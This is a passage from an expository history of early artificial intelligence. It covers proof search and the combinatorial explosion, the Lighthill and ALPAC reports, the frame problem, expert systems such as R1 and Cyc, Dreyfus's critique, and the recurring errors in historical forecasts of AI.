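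For each new subject, however, somebody had to describe the situations, list the possible actions, and specify which actions reduce which differences. This takes a few lines for the Tower of Hanoi, but nobody knew how to do it for running a hospital. Choosing the right description is often most of the work of solving a problem. The program was general in the sense that it kept information about each subject separate from its search method, but it could not obtain that information itself.

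A second approach to general reasoning relied on logic. If people could write down all their knowledge as logical formulas, one good theorem prover could reason about everything. In 1965 the logician John Alan Robinson published resolution, a rule that seemed well suited to this. It works on clauses, which are statements joined by "or". It derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C", because A is either true or false. To prove a conclusion, the prover adds the conclusion's negation to the premises and looks for a contradiction.

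Suppose that any pump with a blown fuse stops, that an alarm sounds for any stopped pump, and that pump 7 has a blown fuse. To prove that the alarm sounds for pump 7:

1. x has no blown fuse, or x has stopped. (premise, for any x)
2. y has not stopped, or the alarm sounds for y. (premise, for any y)
3. Pump 7 has a blown fuse. (premise)
4. The alarm does not sound for pump 7. (denial of the conclusion)
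5. Pump 7 has not stopped. (from 2 and 4, with y as pump 7)
6. Pump 7 has no blown fuse. (from 1 and 5, with x as pump 7)
7. Contradiction. (from 3 and 6)

The rule depends on working out what x and y must stand for, which is harder than it looks. Moews and Shrager found that a routine in the 1956 Logic Theorist could run forever because it kept trying to replace a letter with an expression containing that letter. Robinson used a procedure called unification, which finds a substitution making two expressions match or shows that none exists. Jacques Herbrand had described essentially the same procedure in his doctoral thesis decades earlier.

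Resolution is complete in the sense that if a conclusion follows from the premises, some series of resolution steps leads from the premises and the negated conclusion to a contradiction. This one simple rule can therefore replace all the others, which suits a computer. But the rule doesn't specify which two clauses to combine. A store of 1,000 clauses contains 499,500 pairs, and although most of them do not match, each match adds another clause to the store.

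### The combinatorial explosion

The number of possible step sequences grows exponentially as a problem gets longer, which is called the combinatorial explosion. If 20 steps are possible at every point, there are 400 (20 × 20) sequences of two steps, 8,000 of three, and about 10 trillion of ten. The table shows how long a computer would take to try them all at a million sequences a second.

| Choices at each point | Steps in the proof | Sequences | Time |
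|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 118 days |
| 20 | 20 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 3 trillion years |
| 3 | 20 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 58 minutes |
| 3 | 30 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 6.5 years |

Doubling the length of the proof turns a search of a few months into one that would take far longer than the age of the universe. Faster hardware barely helps. A computer 1,000 times faster could search only 2.3 steps deeper in the same time, and one a billion times faster only about seven steps deeper. These figures overstate the difficulty somewhat, because many sequences are the same steps in a different order and a good program skips the duplicates, but the search time still grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

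A heuristic that cuts 20 choices to three reduces the 20-step search to about an hour, a far greater gain than any plausible improvement in hardware. But it only postpones the explosion, as the last row of the table shows, and it can discard a step that the proof needs. If there is only one proof and the heuristic keeps the right step 95 times in 100, the chance that it keeps all 20 steps is about 36 per cent.

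Much of the early optimism came from success on short proofs. The Logic Theorist mostly found proofs of a few steps, where even mediocre guidance is good enough. These results were poor evidence about longer proofs, because the number of candidates grows much faster than the length of the proof.

### Undecidability and NP-completeness

Two theorems bear on how well machines can search for proofs, but they don't settle whether machines can reason. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is provable, so first-order logic is called undecidable. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability is NP-complete. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each letter makes a propositional formula true. It is NP-complete because a proposed solution is quick to check and any other problem with quickly checkable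 solutions can be quickly translated into it. A fast method for satisfiability would therefore give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. A propositional formula is a theorem exactly when its negation can't be satisfied, so a fast method for satisfiability would also be a fast way to test for theorems.

Both results concern the worst case. One rules out a method that succeeds on every formula. The other, NP-completeness, rules out a method that is always fast, provided that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. But they imply little about the formulas that people care about. Wang observed in 1960 that a question in an undecidable field is often easier to settle than one in a decidable field, and he found that every theorem in *Principia*'s chapters on "every" and "some" belongs to a part of first-order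 logic that a program can decide.

Neither theorem separates machines from people, since people also have no fast way of solving every large satisfiability problem. If people reason well despite these limits, the limits alone cannot prevent a machine from doing so. The practical difficulty is finding good ways to guide the search on the problems that come up.

### Lighthill's report

In Britain, the combinatorial explosion became an issue in a dispute over research funding. The Science Research Council, which funded most university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the group at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge with no background in AI, for an independent opinion. Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972, and the council published it the next year with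 four replies in a collection now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them, which he identified with building robots but which also included general problem solving. He was fairly positive about the first two but considered the bridge a failure. One general cause of disappointment across the field, he wrote, was "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion rapidly cancelled out any gain from faster computers. Programs succeeded only when they were given a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem, as in chess, where the best programs played at the standard of an English county club player. A general-purpose problem solver seemed "as remote as ever".

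McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that "heuristic" usually means a device for reducing it. He was right, and the Dartmouth proposal had already warned against trying all possible answers in order. He also argued that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main purpose, which was to study problem solving, whether by an animal, a person or a machine. But he conceded that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general heuristics for theorem proving, and that belief in general schemes such as the General Problem Solver had led to published predictions that failed because the schemes were inadequate.

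This reply does not answer Lighthill's stronger point, which was that people had supplied the heuristics that worked, one subject at a time. A chess program's success therefore largely reflected its programmers' knowledge of chess. McCarthy answered that nobody yet understood how to represent knowledge in a computer, and that programs could hardly acquire it for themselves until somebody did. This was a reason to continue the research, but it also confirmed that general reasoning was a long way off. Search guided by learning, which present systems use, came much later.

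The replies published with the report were divided. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, proposed that B should stand for basic research and doubted that A and C could flourish without it. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, defended its work and asked for better computers. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill. So did Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh and valued AI chiefly for what it could reveal about the human mind.

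The report's independence is open to question. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found in the archives that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. He also traces the criticisms to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. This doesn't make Lighthill's technical argument wrong, but another reviewer might well have recommended different priorities on the same evidence.

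According to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), funding for basic AI research in Britain quickly dried up, and British academics lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. The next large British programme followed a meeting in September 1982. A month after the meeting, Needham, who had sided with Lighthill, and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

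### What proof search achieved

Proof search went on to succeed at problems that people could state exactly. For example, satisfiability is NP-complete, yet programs called satisfiability solvers now routinely handle formulas with millions of letters. A solver picks a value for one letter and works out which other values this forces. If it reaches a contradiction, it uses resolution to derive a new clause that rules out the combination of values responsible, so it never has to explore that combination again.

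In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to prove that every way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 with two colours contains three numbers of the same colour that satisfy a² + b² = c². The number of possible colourings has more than 2,300 digits, but the computation took about two days on 800 processor cores. It worked because the problem has a lot of structure that solvers can exploit. Solvers still fail on some other formulas with only a few hundred variables.

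Engineers use the same tools to verify programs and computer chips. They write down what a program must do, and a solver looks for an input that makes it do something else. For example, a program might compute the absolute value of a 32-bit whole number by reversing the sign of negative numbers. Its result should never be negative, but a solver quickly finds an exception, −2,147,483,648. The largest positive number that 32 bits can hold in the usual format is 2,147,483,647, so on most computers the result stays negative. If the solver establishes that no exception exists, it has proved that the program meets its specification for all 4.3 billion inputs. People still have to decide whether the specification is the right one.

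The best-known result from mathematics is the Robbins conjecture, posed by Herbert Robbins and proved in 1996 by McCune's program EQP. It states that anything obeying three equations must be a Boolean algebra. Two of the equations mean that the order and grouping of + do not matter. The third is n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x, where + behaves like "or" and n like "not". It is easy to check that every Boolean algebra obeys these equations, but the converse was hard to prove. The mathematician Steve Winker had already shown that adding any one of certain simple properties to the equations would be enough. This gave EQP the much nearer goal of deriving one of those properties, which it did after about eight days of computing.

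## Why did giving programs expert knowledge not make them general?

EQP and the satisfiability solvers worked on problems where somebody had already written down all the relevant facts. But when people state everyday problems, they leave out most of the relevant facts because they expect the listener to know them.

### The box in the pen

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first people to work full-time on machine translation, gave the standard example in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). A boy called John has been looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Many languages use different words for the two, so a translator has to choose. Anyone who knows English chooses the enclosure at once because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing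 pen, but the passage doesn't give any sizes.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped to start research on machine translation, had argued that the meaning of any word becomes clear if one sees enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers. He compared "The pen was in the inkstand" with "The inkstand was in the pen". Both contain the same words, so a program that relies only on which words are nearby will give "pen" the same meaning in both sentences and get one of them wrong.

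Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested storing the missing facts in the machine. He answered that this would take a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". A person who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them all, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

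He admitted that such sentences might be rare in scientific papers, but as long as some occur, a human editor has to check everything. He also warned that once a program had done 80 per cent of the job, the last fifth would take many times the effort of the rest. He was right about the programs that people were writing in 1960 and for decades afterwards, but he went too far in claiming that no "imaginable" program could interpret his sentence. Language models, which acquire the necessary knowledge by training on text, now do it easily.

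### The verdict on machine translation

In 1964 the US government set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess machine translation, on which it had spent about $20 million in ten years. Its chairman was John Pierce, the sceptic of the 1961 panel discussion. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", meaning useful text that no person had translated or edited. After eight years of work, a group at Georgetown University had still needed people to correct its program's output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

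The committee also had some evidence on quality. In one test, people who read uncorrected machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21 per cent slower than those who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. ALPAC also printed four programs' translations of the same article on space biology. One program translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". The article's list of seeds used in experiments included *luk*, which means both "onion" and "bow" in Russian. Two programs printed "onion/bow", and the other two left the word in Russian.

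A public demonstration by Georgetown and IBM ten years earlier had produced much more readable output, such as "TNT is produced from coal". But its organisers had used simple or specially selected text, and ALPAC called such results "deceptively encouraging".

The ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, according to Hutchins (1996). This was harsher than the committee had asked for, since it recommended continued support for computer-based research on language. Its case against translation research was partly economic. The Air Force was paying $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine output, while a government service supplied better human translations for $16 per 1,000 English words. Still, the technical verdict was sound. Victor Yngve of MIT, a researcher the report quoted, had already concluded that adequate translation would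 have to wait until machines could understand the text.

### The frame problem

Suppose that somebody did set out to write the encyclopedia in logic. In 1969 McCarthy and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes described a difficulty that appears even when the world to be described is tiny. Take a robot whose program contains three statements:

1. At the start, the block is red.
2. At the start, the block is on the table.
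3. If the robot moves a thing to a place, the thing is then at that place.

The robot moves the block to the shelf. It follows from statement 3 that the block is now on the shelf. Anyone would say that the block is still red, but that does not follow, because none of the three statements rules out the possibility that moving a block changes its colour. The programmer can add a fourth statement, that moving an object does not change its colour. But similar statements are needed for its weight, its shape and the position of every other object in the room, and then for painting, lifting and every other action. With *n* actions and *m* properties that can change, there may be *n* × *m* such statements to write. For 100 actions and 1,000 properties that is 100,000 statements, nearly all of them about properties that an action does not change. A theorem prover must also use these statements to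 show, after every action in a plan, that each fact it needs is still true.

This is the frame problem. McCarthy's later notes, *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), define it as the problem of how to avoid stating everything an action does not change.

One remedy was STRIPS, a 1971 planning program from the team that built the robot Shakey. In STRIPS, each action has a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add, and every other fact stays unchanged. This is quick, and it works as long as the two lists are complete and nothing except the robot changes the world.

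Logicians tried to solve the problem within logic, using a general rule that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that the obvious versions of this rule give the wrong answer. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a victim. We conclude that the victim dies. But in another version of the story, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives. Each version contains exactly one departure from "things stay as they are", so the rule gives no reason to prefer the sensible one.

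Raymond Reiter published a better solution in 1991, building on the work of several others. It uses one statement per property, listing everything that can change that property. For example, a block is red after an action if and only if the action was painting it red, or it was red before and the action was not painting it some other colour. This cuts 100,000 statements to about 1,000, and for many purposes it solves the technical problem.

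But Reiter's method works only if the list of causes is complete, and the list is rarely complete outside a closed setting such as a warehouse. For example, the block might fall into a tin of paint. Actions also have indirect effects, as when moving a table moves the cup on it, and they can fail for reasons that nobody thought to write down. McCarthy and Hayes considered a man who looks up a telephone number and dials it. He normally gets through, but the page might be missing, someone might have inked out the number, he might be blind, the exchange might be out of order, and so on.

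Philosophers took the name "frame problem" for a broader question, which *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* distinguishes from the technical one. They ask how a mind with millions of beliefs finds the few it should revise when something happens, without checking them all. Reiter's method doesn't answer this, because in it a person has already decided which actions affect which properties.

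### Rules taken from specialists

An obvious way round these difficulties is to choose a field so narrow that a person can write down nearly everything that matters in it. That was the idea behind expert systems. The following three rules are a toy version of one that checks orders for computers:

- **Rule A.** If the order has a disk drive with no controller, add a controller.
- **Rule B.** If a controller has no slot and every cabinet is full, add a cabinet.
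- **Rule C.** If a controller has no slot and some cabinet has a free slot, put the controller there.

A customer orders a disk drive and one cabinet, which is already full of other parts. The program compares every rule with the order and finds that only rule A applies, so it adds a controller. When it compares them again, rule A no longer applies, but rule B does because there is no room for the new controller, so the program adds a cabinet. On the third pass only rule C applies, and the program puts the controller in the new cabinet. Then no rule applies, and the program stops with a complete order.

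R1, a much larger program of this sort, was written by John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University to configure VAX-11/780 computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). A typical machine had about 90 components, chosen from 420, and orders often left out something essential. McDermott (1980) reported in *R1* that the program had 772 rules. On average, any one of three rules might follow a given rule, so a program that had to guess would soon run into the combinatorial explosion. R1 almost never guessed, because its rules contained enough detail to identify the right step, whereas the Logic Theorist had relied on search. R1 usually found a configuration in a single path of about 800 steps.

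In late 1979 six experts checked R1's configurations for 50 orders, spending an hour or two on each, and found 12 pieces of faulty knowledge. After McDermott's team corrected the rules, R1 configured all the orders correctly. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders. An anonymous blog post, *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year*, gives the usual estimate of DEC's annual savings in its title, though other accounts put the figure at $25 million. Savings of either size would explain why so many companies wanted their own expert systems.

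### What the rules cost, and where they failed

Much of what R1 needed was not written down anywhere. From five or six days of tutoring and two manuals, McDermott wrote fewer than 200 rules, and the resulting program made many mistakes on anything complicated. For the next four months he showed its output to specialists and asked them what was wrong. They were good at spotting errors but found it unnatural to state their knowledge in general terms. People in the field called this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

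DEC had to keep updating the program after it was good enough to use, because the company kept changing its products. After seven years the program had about 6,200 rules, and DEC's staff were changing roughly half of them every year. Its results were still satisfactory, but it had become so hard to modify that DEC designed a new rule language and began rewriting the program.

Expert systems also failed abruptly outside their field, a weakness researchers called brittleness. Suppose the customer in the toy example already owns a suitable controller and only wants a replacement drive. A human clerk might well ask whether the customer needs a controller, but Rule A adds one anyway because nobody thought to write a rule for this case. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later account of the Cyc project, describes a program with many rules about skin diseases that are useless for anything else. The program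 lacks the fact that inanimate objects never fall ill, so it could diagnose a rash from a description of a rusty car.

Adding more rules of the same kind does not make these programs general. Rules about disk controllers do not help a program about skin, and neither set of rules contains the ordinary knowledge that the clerk and the doctor share.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Governments nevertheless took expert systems as a sign of what was coming. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, which would run logical inference directly and in parallel. The target was 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second, when ordinary machines performed perhaps 10,000 to 100,000. The computers were also meant to converse in ordinary language and to translate with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and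 90 per cent accuracy, with people handling the rest.

The project cost about $400 million. It produced parallel machines that reached the lower end of the speed target, and a theorem prover that ran on them settled some open questions in algebra. But ordinary commercial computers had improved so much by 1992 that few people wanted the special hardware, and the ministry offered the software free of charge. The project produced nothing like the promised conversation or translation. Faster inference helped programs reason from stated premises, but it did not supply the missing premises that Bar-Hillel had identified as the difficulty. By 1992 the market for expert systems had also collapsed, as some researchers had warned in 1984 it might.

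### Cyc

The most direct attempt to supply the missing premises began in Texas, at a research consortium that American companies had founded partly in response to the Japanese project. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, blamed both brittleness and the acquisition bottleneck on the lack of general knowledge, and proposed to spend a decade writing it down. They argued that a program with a broad stock of facts could fall back on them when its specialised rules did not cover a case. It would also become easier to extend, since a person could add a new item by copying a similar one and editing it. In time, the program would suggest the edits by analogy. Given an analogy between medicine and warfare, for instance, it could take a rule about infiltrating an enemy and propose a medical counterpart.

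Ten years later the project had taken about a hundred person-years. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported around 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms, including that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter while half a table is not a table. One problem he wanted Cyc to solve was Bar-Hillel's box and pen.

Lenat's team found how much such facts depend on circumstances. "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" is false in the dark and during heart surgery, so they had to attach each fact to one or more contexts and write further rules for carrying facts from one context to another. They also dropped numerical degrees of certainty, because dozens of people were inventing the numbers. Lenat wrote that he and Shepherd had started "knowing we had little chance of success", but he now expected Cyc to reach the point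 where it could help programs to learn and to understand text, and he had high hopes for the next ten years.

Cyc found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could type a request for patients with a particular history, and the system was meant to explain its reasoning for each patient it chose. Even this project involved adding new medical knowledge to Cyc. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total after forty years at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), which contains extracts from the same essay, adds that Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough.

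These totals allow a rough test of the 1985 plan. If existing knowledge made new knowledge easier to add, output per person should have risen sharply. It was about 10,000 axioms per person-year up to 1995, and about 15,000 over the project's whole life by Liu's figures. The comparison is crude because some of those years went into applications, and programs may have generated some of the rules. Still, the record looks much more like steady manual labour than the work of a system that had begun to teach itself. Cycorp, the company that took over the project, was secretive, so outsiders had little chance to test the system's abilities.

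### Dreyfus's argument and the replies

Hubert Dreyfus had predicted this kind of trouble in 1965, when the usual diagnosis was that programs needed better heuristics. He argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that people do not reach intelligent behaviour by the route the programs took. His best example was a chess player whom Newell and Simon had recorded thinking aloud. The player noticed that an opposing rook was undefended, and only then began to work through moves and replies. Dreyfus held that a marginal awareness of the whole board let the player zero in on the promising area without checking the alternatives one by one. He thought people understand language in a similar way. A listener uses the situation to settle what a word means and ignores any ambiguity that makes no difference, whereas a program must first reduce everything to separate, exactly defined items.

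He concluded that progress on games and puzzles was no evidence of progress towards general intelligence, and that digital computers were the wrong type of machine for much of what people do. He recommended partnerships between people and computers in the short run and research on non-digital machines in the long run.

Many AI researchers were furious. In 1968 Seymour Papert of MIT attacked Dreyfus's facts and reasoning in a memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". Simon's reply was more useful because it included an experiment. In 1973 he and William Chase showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Masters therefore seem to read the board by recognising familiar patterns, perhaps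 50,000 of them, and Simon argued that a program could hold these as rules of the form "if this pattern is present, consider that move".

This is a good answer to the suggestion that expert perception is mysterious, but it doesn't show that anyone can write the patterns down, and nobody ever wrote out the 50,000 patterns. Minsky accepted more of the point about context. In 1974 he proposed storing knowledge in "frames", bundles of default expectations about situations such as a child's birthday party. Frames gave programs some context, but a person still had to write each frame, and the program had to select the right one.

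Most of Dreyfus's case against symbolic AI, meaning programs built from explicit symbols and hand-written rules, has held up. Early successes did not extend to everyday reasoning, and specialists could not state much of what they knew. Cyc is the strongest evidence that decades of rule-writing do not solve these problems. One project can't prove that the approach is impossible, but nobody has come close to succeeding with it.

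His claims about digital computers were too broad. One mistake was assuming that a machine must copy the human method to match the human result. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining up to 200 million positions a second, whereas a human player can simply notice an undefended rook.

The more important mistake is to assume that a machine obeying exact rules must have rules about the things it deals with. Dreyfus may be right that a chess master or a listener follows no rules about rooks or pens, but a machine might still do what they do by following exact rules about something else. A neural network on an ordinary digital chip follows rules for multiplying and adding numbers, none of them about pens, yet such networks can tell which kind of pen holds a toy box. In 1992 Dreyfus treated neural networks as separate from symbolic AI and more promising, though he doubted that they would generalise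 as people do.

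## Which errors of judgement did the missed forecasts share?

Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in computing, yet in 1965 he judged the prospects of AI better than most of its founders did. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that the founders should have been the better guides by any reasonable measure. To avoid hindsight, Armstrong and his colleagues judged the Dartmouth proposal by what people knew in 1955, and found it quite sensible.

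The four proposers had direct experience of what computers could do. They were used to approaching a complicated problem by making a simple model and improving it, and intelligence looked like another such problem. Computers had already taken over long calculations from skilled people, and nothing in 1955 suggested that parsing an English sentence would be much harder.

There were reasons for doubt even then. Philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the mind is, and logic and information theory might have succeeded only because they had dealt with the easiest problems. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, enough for about 9,000 characters, so anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine was assuming most of what the brain does is unnecessary. Armstrong and colleagues think the proposal needed only more admissions of uncertainty. That seems fair for the proposal, which set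 no date for general intelligence, but it would be too lenient for the forecasts of the next ten years, when people had working programs to learn from.

### Mistaking a first success for a first step

Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that an early success will lead to steady progress toward the goal. Gelernter's failed forecast about number theory is a clear case. He supported it by pointing out that three years earlier most people had not expected his geometry program to exist so soon. But that program had proved only school exercises, and he had no evidence that its methods would work in a harder field.

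Bar-Hillel had seen the same thing in machine translation. After solving many problems in the first year, many researchers thought a working system was near. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. If a team solves 80 of a project's 100 problems in two years, the other 20 will take six months at the same rate, but five years if each is ten times as hard.

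Dreyfus remarked that by the field's definition of progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. But in chess the early programs were a first step, since programs went from losing to a child in 1960 to beating the world champion in 1997 largely by searching faster and deeper. Early successes rarely test whether a method will keep working as the problems get harder. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) gave a description of GPT-3, an early large language model, as a "step toward general intelligence" as an example of the fallacy of mistaking an early success for progress towards the final goal. GPT-3's successors can do so many more kinds of work that the description now looks about right.

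### Mistaking chess for thought

Many of the first AI researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would reveal the core of human intellect. Muehlhauser quotes the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, who recalled that these researchers expected to find a few great principles in chess and apply them to everything else that requires intelligence.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov but could do nothing else of interest, which showed that forecasters were wrong to treat chess skill as a sign of general reasoning. People make this mistake because a person who plays chess well can also hold a conversation and find the way home. The inference doesn't work for a machine built only to play chess. Feigenbaum and McCorduck noted that it is shaky even for people, because some brilliant players are otherwise unexceptional and some brilliant people play mediocre chess.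 Even if Simon's chess prediction had come true on time in 1967, it would have been very weak support for his claim that machines would soon be able to do any work a man can do.

### Mistaking what is hard for people for what is hard

Forecasters also tended to judge how hard a task would be for machines by how hard people find it. Chess and mathematics take people years of study, while seeing takes no effort, so forecasters expected machines that had made a start on the hard tasks to manage the easy ones soon. Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He explained that the senses and movement developed over a billion years of evolution, whereas deliberate reasoning evolved much more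 recently. People see and walk so well that they don't notice how much work their brains are doing.

Bar-Hillel, one of the field's most determined sceptics, underestimated, for example, how hard it would be to build a machine that reads print, a task most seven-year-olds can do. In 1957 a translation researcher named Reifler expected that within about two years a device would read a whole page at a glance. Bar-Hillel, who collected failed forecasts, quoted this one in 1959 and then passed on an estimate he thought was more careful, five years for a reliable and versatile print reader. In 1963 Anthony Oettinger of Harvard could foresee only machines that handled very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript.

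Avoiding this error was not enough to make a forecast accurate. Good recognised that matching a lizard would be the hard part, but he still expected success by 1978.

Moravec's paradox also doesn't have to hold forever. It was hard to write rules for recognising a letter because people can't describe how they recognise one, but a program that learns from examples doesn't need the rules. Since about 2010 such programs have become good at recognising speech and images. In 2021 Mitchell still counted carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, but four years later Jones and Bergen found that GPT-4.5 could pass for a person in a five-minute chat.

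### Trusting words that nobody had made precise

The Dartmouth group understood words such as "abstraction" well enough to use them, and could capture a little of their meaning in a formal model. Armstrong and colleagues think the group concluded from this that it could capture all of their meaning. Simon and Newell's reply to Bellman, that they used "think", "learn" and "create" in the ordinary sense, has the same weakness, because a programmer can't work out from a word's ordinary meaning what to write or how much work remains.

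In 1976 Drew McDermott called this habit the "wishful mnemonic". He warned that a researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND may mislead many people, most of all himself. McDermott suggested naming it G0034 instead and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 performs part of understanding.

SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, responded sensibly to typed requests such as "pick up a big red block" in a small simulated world. If we replace its labels "red", "block" and "pick up" with G1, G2 and G3, the program works exactly as before. Its set of correct relations among tokens in one tiny world is a real achievement, but the English words make it look far more general. Forecasters who judged the program by its labels were likely to greatly underestimate how much work remained.

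Mitchell extends the point to the tests researchers use to measure progress. By 2021 machines had outscored people on tests with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in their names, sometimes by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. These names led journalists to report that computers read better than people.

### Experts who never find out that they were wrong

Forecasters might have corrected these errors if they had quickly learned whether their predictions were right. Armstrong and colleagues draw on psychological research which found that the quality of expert judgement depends more on the type of task than on the type of expert. Experts tend to judge well when a task repeats, when it can be split into parts and when they soon learn the result, and badly when it is unique and the result is years away. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained,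 but Simon had to wait ten years to find out whether his chess prediction was right.

Even when the outcome is known, vague wording can let forecasters score themselves generously, as Simon did. Ray Kurzweil's record has been tested more systematically. Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to assess 172 statements about 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The volunteers rated 42 per cent as true or weakly true, which is respectable for ten-year forecasts, many of them specific. Kurzweil's own assessment gave him 102 out of 108. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his model, which extrapolates trends in computing, deserves more trust than his judgement.

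They also distinguish problems that yield to effort from problems that need a new idea. People can often estimate how long it will take to do more of something they already know how to do. The steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which thousands of engineers have kept up for decades, is the best-known example. Their example of the other kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove, and still nobody in 2014 had a sound way to estimate when a proof would appear. (One did appear, with the help of AI, in November 2026.)

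McCarthy made the same distinction between new ideas and effort when he asked for the Einsteins before the Manhattan Project, and it explains why his range of dates was so wide. A problem that needs a new idea may be far from solved, or somebody may have the idea next year. Most of the early forecasters wrote as though only effort was missing. They needed to show that but couldn't, because nobody had a list of the unsolved parts.

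### Ninety-five dated forecasts

Armstrong and colleagues also looked for patterns in a larger sample of 257 statements about the future of AI, made between 1950 and 2012. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had gathered the statements, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. The dates were widely scattered, with a standard deviation of 26 years after excluding those beyond 2100, and they did not converge over time. Over a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and the forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern. The data did not support the popular explanation that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

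Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result was that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, which would suggest that knowing the field doesn't help. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced this result to a misread spreadsheet. The published data had no column for who was an expert. It did have a column for how each forecaster had reached the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". This applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same numbers of "experts" and "non-experts" that Armstrong and Sotala had reported. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups, because they had sometimes given reasons and sometimes not. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

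Armstrong then divided the forecasts by who had made them:

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

So the groups do seem to differ, though each is small. The people working on general intelligence may be more optimistic because they know more, or because people who expect success soon are more likely to choose that work. The table can't separate these explanations. The correction doesn't affect the wide scatter or the cluster around 20 years, since neither depends on who counts as an expert.

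But Muehlhauser gives a reason not to rely heavily on those patterns either. He found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in an edited version of the collection came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The institute that commissioned the search had ties to both the futurists and the website that carried most of the interviews, so its searchers probably collected the forecasts they could find most easily. Contractors who knew the machine learning community better might have found quite different dates.

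### Money, publicity and the AI winter

Some of the exaggeration came from the way research was funded. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money was scarce "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Moravec similarly said that researchers had promised DARPA, the US defence research agency, more than they delivered. They felt they couldn't promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more.

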